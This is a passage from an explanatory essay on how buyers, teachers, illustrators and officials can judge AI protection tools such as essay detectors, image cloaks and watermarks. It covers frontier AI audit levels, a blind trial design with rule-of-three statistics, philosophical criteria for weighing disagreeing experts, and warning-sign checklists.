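When the evidence is confidential, outsiders need someone they trust to examine it for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as training processes, internal records and the models' inner workings. The public would get a summary without the confidential details.

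Most outside assessments of AI protections reportedly use only publicly available information and products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope, and whether the findings are published. For example, Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, allegedly had negative findings removed from an outside report.

Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

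- Level 1 is the best of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all companies with models near the frontier.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

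For example, a company might claim that its staff review every alarm from the software that monitors its AI. Near the bottom of the scale, an auditor would mostly rely on the company's description of this process. Higher up, the auditor would check the records and interview the staff. At the top, the auditor would also be able to tell whether the company had prepared the records for the visit.

The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the model is. An auditor could examine a company at level 2 and conclude that its security was poor. A level displayed as a badge on a company's website, without the findings, could easily mislead people, as the TRUSTe seal did. A policymaker who hears that a model "has been audited" needs to know both the level and the conclusion.

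Several of the proposed safeguards would address failures that other industries have had. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anderson complained that makers of security products did this. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since an update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. And they suggest a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States.

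It is not yet settled who should pay for audits. If the audited company pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, just as a seal provider does when every refusal loses it a customer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Some of them work for organisations that assess or certify AI and other products, and those organisations might gain business if governments adopted the plan. That is no reason to reject it, but officials should get advice on the standards from people who wouldn't be paid to apply them.

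Governments could speed up the adoption of audits by requiring them when they buy AI systems, especially for health care and defence. They would then be better informed than the schools that relied on Evolv's advertising when they bought its scanners.

### When the government tests in secret

A government can also test models itself. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

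There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers. But officials could say which models they had tested, for which dangers, and whether a developer had to fix anything before release, without teaching anyone how to do harm. If they publish none of that, a buyer who hears that the government tested a model can't tell whether the testers found no problems, found problems and let them pass, or hardly looked.

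## What a non-expert can find out alone, and whom to believe

A buyer who can't get test results from the maker or the government can sometimes run a small test. For example, a head teacher who is considering EssayGuard may have essays that pupils wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People wrote all of them, so if EssayGuard flags one as AI-written, she can tell it is wrong without knowing how the software works.

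### A trial with essays of known origin

Thailand's test of the GT200 worked because the operators didn't know which box held the explosive. The head teacher can set up something similar with a colleague:

1. She picks 60 old essays like the ones she wants to check, each by a different pupil, and removes the names. She avoids essays that have appeared online, because EssayGuard's maker may have trained the detector on them.
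2. Her colleague has a chatbot write 40 essays on the same questions, mixes them with the old ones, numbers all 100 files and keeps the list of which is which.
3. Before starting, she writes down which verdicts will count as a flag.
4. She runs every file through EssayGuard, notes the verdicts, and only then looks at the list.

Hiding the list matters less than it did in Thailand, because a program can't pick up hints from the person using it. But it still helps, because many detectors give verdicts such as "mixed", and a teacher who knows that a pupil wrote the essay may be tempted not to count that as a mistake. The essays should come from different pupils. A detector that mistakes one pupil's style for a chatbot's will probably do so every time, so sixty essays by six pupils would show only how EssayGuard treats six styles.

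If EssayGuard clears all 60 old essays, its false positive rate may still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags a share *p* of human essays has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of clearing *n* of them in a row. That chance drops below 5 percent, the usual statistical cutoff, when *p* is above about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on Pangram's false positive rate. For 60 essays, 3/60 is 5 percent, so a clean result supports "under 5 percent" with 95 percent confidence. To support "under 0.5 percent", she needs 600 essays without a mistake.

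| Old essays, all cleared | False positive rate is probably below | Chance that a detector with a 1 percent rate would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 600 | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |

A small trial is much better at exposing a bad detector than at confirming a good one. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays will clear all 60 in a trial more than half the time, so if none are flagged, the head teacher can't tell it from one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. But a detector that wrongly flags 10 percent would clear all 60 only about once in 550 trials.

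If EssayGuard wrongly flags one of the 60 essays, the upper limit rises from 5 to about 8 percent, and three wrong flags raise it to about 12 percent. The head teacher shouldn't leave a flagged essay out of the count for being unusual, since unusual essays are the most likely to get an honest pupil into trouble.

She can also fool herself by trying many products. If she tests ten detectors that each wrongly flag 5 percent of human essays, there is about a 38 percent chance that at least one will clear all 60. She should therefore test the best one again on essays she hasn't used yet.

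Few schools have 600 suitable essays, but ten schools with 60 each could pool their results if they used the same version and settings. However, the average could hide a much higher rate at a school where many pupils are still learning English.

The 40 chatbot essays are there to test how often EssayGuard misses chatbot writing. If it catches 30 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 percent, and that range applies only to unedited essays from that chatbot.

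The same method works for some other tools. A picture editor can make 60 pictures with a generator that adds a SynthID watermark, send them through the messaging app her sources use, and see how many the public checker still recognises. She can then check 60 of her own photographs for false alarms.

### What a clean result leaves open

When a trial finds no cases of a side effect, medical researchers can use the rule of three, which estimates that the true rate is probably below three divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions matter for AI protections. An illustrator who has posted 300 cloaked pictures and hasn't seen an imitation can't conclude that the cloak fails less than 1 percent of the time.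 The rule works only if she would have noticed a failure, and she would probably never see most imitations.

A trial on ordinary samples also shows little about determined opponents. The head teacher's colleague pasted in the chatbot's essays unchanged, but a pupil who wants to cheat can keep rewording an essay until it passes. The head teacher could ask a colleague who is good with computers to spend an evening trying to get a chatbot essay past EssayGuard. If he succeeds, a pupil probably could too, but failure would show only that one person couldn't do it in one evening.

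Results also go out of date, so the head teacher should note the date and the version of EssayGuard she tested, and repeat the trial when the maker updates it or pupils start using a new chatbot. She may need new essays each time, because some online services keep what customers upload, and a maker could train the next version on the old ones.

Users cannot learn from home tests what another company does in private, such as whether it trained on an old copy of a website. For that, they have to rely on people who know more.

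### Two experts who disagree

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice can't use her own opinion of the subject, because she has none or doesn't trust it. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in experts "blind", but Goldman replied that a novice can be justified in thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other, even if she can't follow those reasons.

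Glaze's makers think it is a useful deterrent even if its protection can't last, while Hönig and colleagues think it can't reliably protect artists. An illustrator deciding whether to rely on Glaze can't check either team's code.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments that the experts give, and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- the experts' credentials and what people who can judge experts think of them
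- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted criteria for deciding whom to believe that anyone with a high school education and web access could use. She recommends judging whether people have the expertise to know what they claim, are honest, and respond to evidence against their claims.

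### Arguments and replies

The illustrator can't tell which argument is right, but she can see whether each side answers the other. Elizabeth Anderson uses the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a claim after somebody has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who denies evolution says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't responded to the palaeontologist's evidence.

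By this standard, Glaze's makers did well when they answered Hönig and colleagues' attack in detail, and less well when they left LightShed off their website's list of attacks. Omitting an attack is weaker evidence against someone than repeating a refuted claim, and Anderson applies her test only where the two sides have clearly engaged with each other.

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this kind of evidence mostly rewards good debaters (*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, 2024). A well-prepared industry spokesman can have a smooth answer to everything, while a real expert who isn't used to debating may look worse. Goldman also warned about this, and considered speed and polish much weaker evidence than having an answer at all.

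This is a good reason to compare written replies instead of live debates. The illustrator can also look for a reply that reports a new test. Someone can check a claim like "Our new version catches this, and this is how often", but not "our technology is constantly improving".

### How many experts agree

Goldman showed that having more experts on one side may add nothing to the case for believing it. Suppose a reviewer approves 80 percent of cloaks that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Her approval is four times as likely if a cloak works. If the illustrator thought the chances were even before the reviewer approved a cloak, she should now think there is an 80 percent chance that it works.

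If a second reviewer of the same quality runs a separate test and agrees, the two results together are 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely if the cloak works than if it doesn't, and the chance that it works rises from 80 to 94 percent. But if the second reviewer simply repeats whatever the first one writes, he would agree whether or not the cloak works, so the chance stays at 80 percent. It also stays at 80 percent if he repeats only 40 percent of what the first one writes, so long as he is no more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one.

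In general, a second opinion adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first says it works, and it does) > P(second agrees | first says it works, and it doesn't).

If ten articles quote an AI detector's "99 percent accuracy" and all took the figure from the maker's website, they provide about as much evidence as one article. A buyer can check by following each article's links to see where the number came from.

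In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects this principle as a general rule and thinks that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution is that people's choice of whom to repeat can be informative. If a librarian quotes only testers whose earlier results held up, her quoting a tester is some evidence that the tester is good. But to use this evidence, the illustrator has to know how the librarian chooses testers, and she rarely knows how a software review website chooses them.

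Elizabeth Anderson recommends looking for surveys of the research, surveys of experts and joint statements by leaders in the field. If there is no consensus yet, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Experts rarely reach a consensus on a whole product, but they agree on some narrower points. Anthropic and outside testers agree that thorough paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark, and Glaze's makers and their critics agree that its protection won't last forever. A claim that both sides of a dispute accept is usually the safest one for a novice to rely on, especially if it is inconvenient for one of them.

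Suspending judgment about a tool means not relying on it, even partly. For example, a head teacher who doesn't know whether to trust EssayGuard shouldn't punish anyone because of it.

### Credentials

Elizabeth Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, and scientists trained in the field. At the top are active researchers, researchers whose results others build on, and the field's leaders. She thinks the weight of someone's testimony rises especially steeply over the top three levels.

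The ladder can help the illustrator discount a software reviewer or an enthusiastic influencer, but it doesn't help her choose between Glaze's makers and Hönig's team, because both actively research this subject. Levy argues that this is typical, because lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. For example, people who spread doubt about climate science won the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

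Credentials also don't make up for a missing test. Thailand's test with four boxes was better evidence of whether the GT200 worked than the reputation of the forensic scientist who had vouched for it.

### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased, because companies may have paid for studies mainly of their most promising drugs. But a buyer has reason to discount a favourable study that the maker paid for, and to take an unfavourable one very seriously.

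An industry-funded study can be accurate and still mislead. Levy describes how the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A maker of AI detectors could pay an honest university to test its product only on essays that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. The result would be correct but almost useless to a school whose pupils reword the chatbot's essays.

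Elizabeth Anderson therefore looks for payments and for signs of dishonesty, such as using data selectively or misrepresenting opponents. Workado's customers could have found a sign of dishonesty, because the students who built the underlying model had publicly posted its much lower accuracy on non-academic text.

Researchers who try to break protection tools have an interest in the result too. A successful attack can bring them a publication and headlines, while a failed one usually brings them nothing. If ten teams try to defeat a cloak and only one succeeds, the public may hear only about that one. Levy mentions the same problem in medicine and psychology, where studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

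Selective publication matters less for the claim that somebody can defeat a cloak, because one working method proves it, and copyists can use that method no matter how many other teams failed. It matters more for claims about how easily or how often an attack works. LightShed, for instance, did much worse against Mist when another team ran it. The illustrator can therefore accept that experts can get past Glaze but doubt claims about how many ordinary copyists will.

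Levy objects that novices can't weigh such interests against each other, since scientists also want grants and prestige. This is a serious problem in disputes about a whole science, but less so with a product, because the maker loses sales if a test goes badly, while a consumer group that bought the product in a shop does not.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check an expert's record, he argues, because some claims that are hard to judge when the expert makes them become easy to judge later. In 2000, almost nobody could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't.

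Glaze's makers were right to warn that its protection wouldn't last, but the success rates they reported held up less well in outside tests. So an illustrator has good reason to believe the makers' warnings, and to wait for outside tests before relying on their success rates.

Levy thinks track records rarely settle the disputes people care about. If a car's new brake pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy also argues that if a simple record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it.

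The bomb detectors are a good counterexample to his second point, since governments bought them for years without running the simple trial that would have shown they didn't work. People often don't use evidence that is easy to get, perhaps because those responsible for checking didn't want to know the answer.

### Can a novice really judge experts?

Levy's objection applies to all these criteria. He agrees that they are sensible and that people use them, but thinks they only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will believe an expert with a university post, and someone who trusts a particular vendor will believe the experts whom the vendor quotes. Both are checking credentials, but if the second person trusts the wrong institutions, checking more carefully won't help.

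He compares a novice who judges between experts to a scientist who speaks confidently about another field. Philosophers call that "epistemic trespassing", and it is a reason to doubt the scientist's judgment. For example, a novice would need to know how a field works to decide whether its experts agree because of the evidence or because they copy one another.

Levy's objection is weakest where the buyer can run a test. A head teacher who puts 60 old essays through EssayGuard already knows who wrote them, so she needs to trust only her own records and some simple arithmetic, not another institution. Climate science, Levy's main example, is different because nobody can check it with such a simple test.

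His objection is much stronger for Claude's text watermark, which most people can't test, and for opt-outs. A website owner can't check whether a company trained on her pages, so she can only choose whom to believe. Levy recommends better public signals of who is reliable. He notes that when trade grew too large for buyers to know the sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed ways to vouch for goods. An independent body with the power to inspect training records would similarly vouch for whether companies honor opt-outs.

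### Warning signs, and when they mislead

Buyers of encryption software had the same problem in the 1990s. Matt Curtin pointed out in *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (1998) that good and bad encryption programs are hard to tell apart because they all produce garbled text. Schneier, in *Crypto-Gram* (1999), thought that most bad products came from well-meaning people, because anyone can invent a code that they can't break themselves. For the same reason, a cloak may not be strong even if its own makers can't defeat it.

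Five warning signs apply especially well to AI protections. Four are adapted from Curtin's guide, and the fifth, about accuracy figures, comes from the track record of AI detectors.

**The maker doesn't name the threat.** Curtin tells buyers to ask whether the spy is somebody's little sister, a company or a government, and whether the secret has to last five minutes or a hundred years. A cloak that "protects your art from AI" could be meant to stop a hobbyist or a company training a new model. This warning sign is rarely misleading, because a maker who has thought about the threat can describe it in a sentence.

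A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were false alarms and how many were misses, but it isn't proof of a bad product. Marketing departments like short claims, and the full results may be in a technical report.

**Secret methods.** Curtin advises against encryption software whose method is secret, because experts can take the program apart and find the method anyway. Curtin compares good encryption to a lock that burglars can't open even after studying its mechanism. Schneier went further and wrote that a company that won't discuss its method must have something to hide.

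Secrecy can be a badly misleading warning sign for AI protections. A watermark's key has to stay secret even when the method is public, and a maker may have good reason to limit access to a detector too. But a buyer should worry when a maker also stops outsiders from measuring how often the product fails, because they can do that without seeing the key or the program.

Curtin calls "unbreakable" a common sign of snake oil, but notes that some companies have a serious reason to use the word. Their product may be unbreakable under limited conditions, such as when nobody steals the laptop. A signed label also gives a true but narrow guarantee, since it is hard to forge but can easily be lost. Buyers should ask what a guarantee covers and what would make it fail.

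**Testimonials.** Curtin distrusts claims that unnamed experts have examined a product, and advises against relying on newspaper and magazine reviews, whose writers usually can't test encryption. Schneier's example is WinXFiles, a program for viewing and encrypting pictures, which reviewers rated highly even though it stored a thinly disguised copy of the password in the encrypted file. He advises asking for the reviewers' names and a copy of the review. Evolv's customers would have had reason to ask for all 52 pages of the report on its scanners.

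Some of the old warning signs are out of date. Curtin warned against encryption products that used neural networks, but almost every good AI detector now uses one. Schneier warned that a bad product may show none of his signs and a good one may show several. Curtin expected reputable companies to use silly marketing now and then, and thought a product was probably snake oil only if it showed several signs. A warning sign is therefore a reason to ask more about a product, and the answers should count for more than the sign.

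### Questions for a user

How much a bad answer matters depends on what the user would lose. An illustrator may reasonably use a free cloak despite several bad answers if she would have posted the pictures anyway and doesn't mind how it makes them look. But if the cloak would lead her to post more pictures, one bad answer may be enough to change her mind.

| Question | Answer that should count against the tool |
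|---|---|
| Whom or what is it meant to stop? | "AI" in general, or an opponent the user isn't worried about |
| How often does it fail on material like the user's? For a detector, how many false alarms and how many misses? | One accuracy figure, or results from a different kind of material |
| Who ran the test, and where is the full report? | Only the maker, or nobody outside the company may read it |
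| Who has tried to defeat it, and what happened? | "Nobody has ever beaten it", without saying who tried, or silence about a published attack |
| Can the user try it on cases where she knows the answer? | No, although the maker could easily allow it, or it fails the trial |
| If it stopped working, how would she find out? | She wouldn't, and she would be taking bigger risks because she trusted it |

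### Questions for an official

An official has more power than a user because she can refuse to sign the contract until the vendor answers her questions. Her mistakes also affect people who had no say in the purchase. She should put the vendor's answers into the contract, since a salesman's assurance may be worth little after the purchase.

| Question | Answer that should count against the product or the rule |
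|---|---|
| What will happen to someone the tool flags? | A flag is enough for a punishment, or the accused person can't challenge it |
| How many false alarms are acceptable, and does the tool stay within that limit on the buyer's own material? | The vendor refuses a trial, or will accept only its own test |
| May the buyer publish the results under the product's name? | The contract forbids it |
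| What happens when the vendor updates the product or a new AI model comes out? | No notice, no new test, or no way to cancel |
| What must stay secret, and who outside the company can test the rest? | Nobody, even under strict conditions |
| For a law, what result would show that the rule isn't working, and who will look for it? | Nobody can describe such a result, or only the regulated companies will look |

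A law that requires "effective" watermarks does badly on the last question, because a company can decide what the word means. A law could instead require companies to publish how many marked pictures their detectors miss and how many unmarked ones they flag. All companies would test their detectors on the same set of pictures, which an outside laboratory had sent through ordinary messaging apps. Lawmakers could compare the published figures after a year and then set a reasonable maximum error rate.
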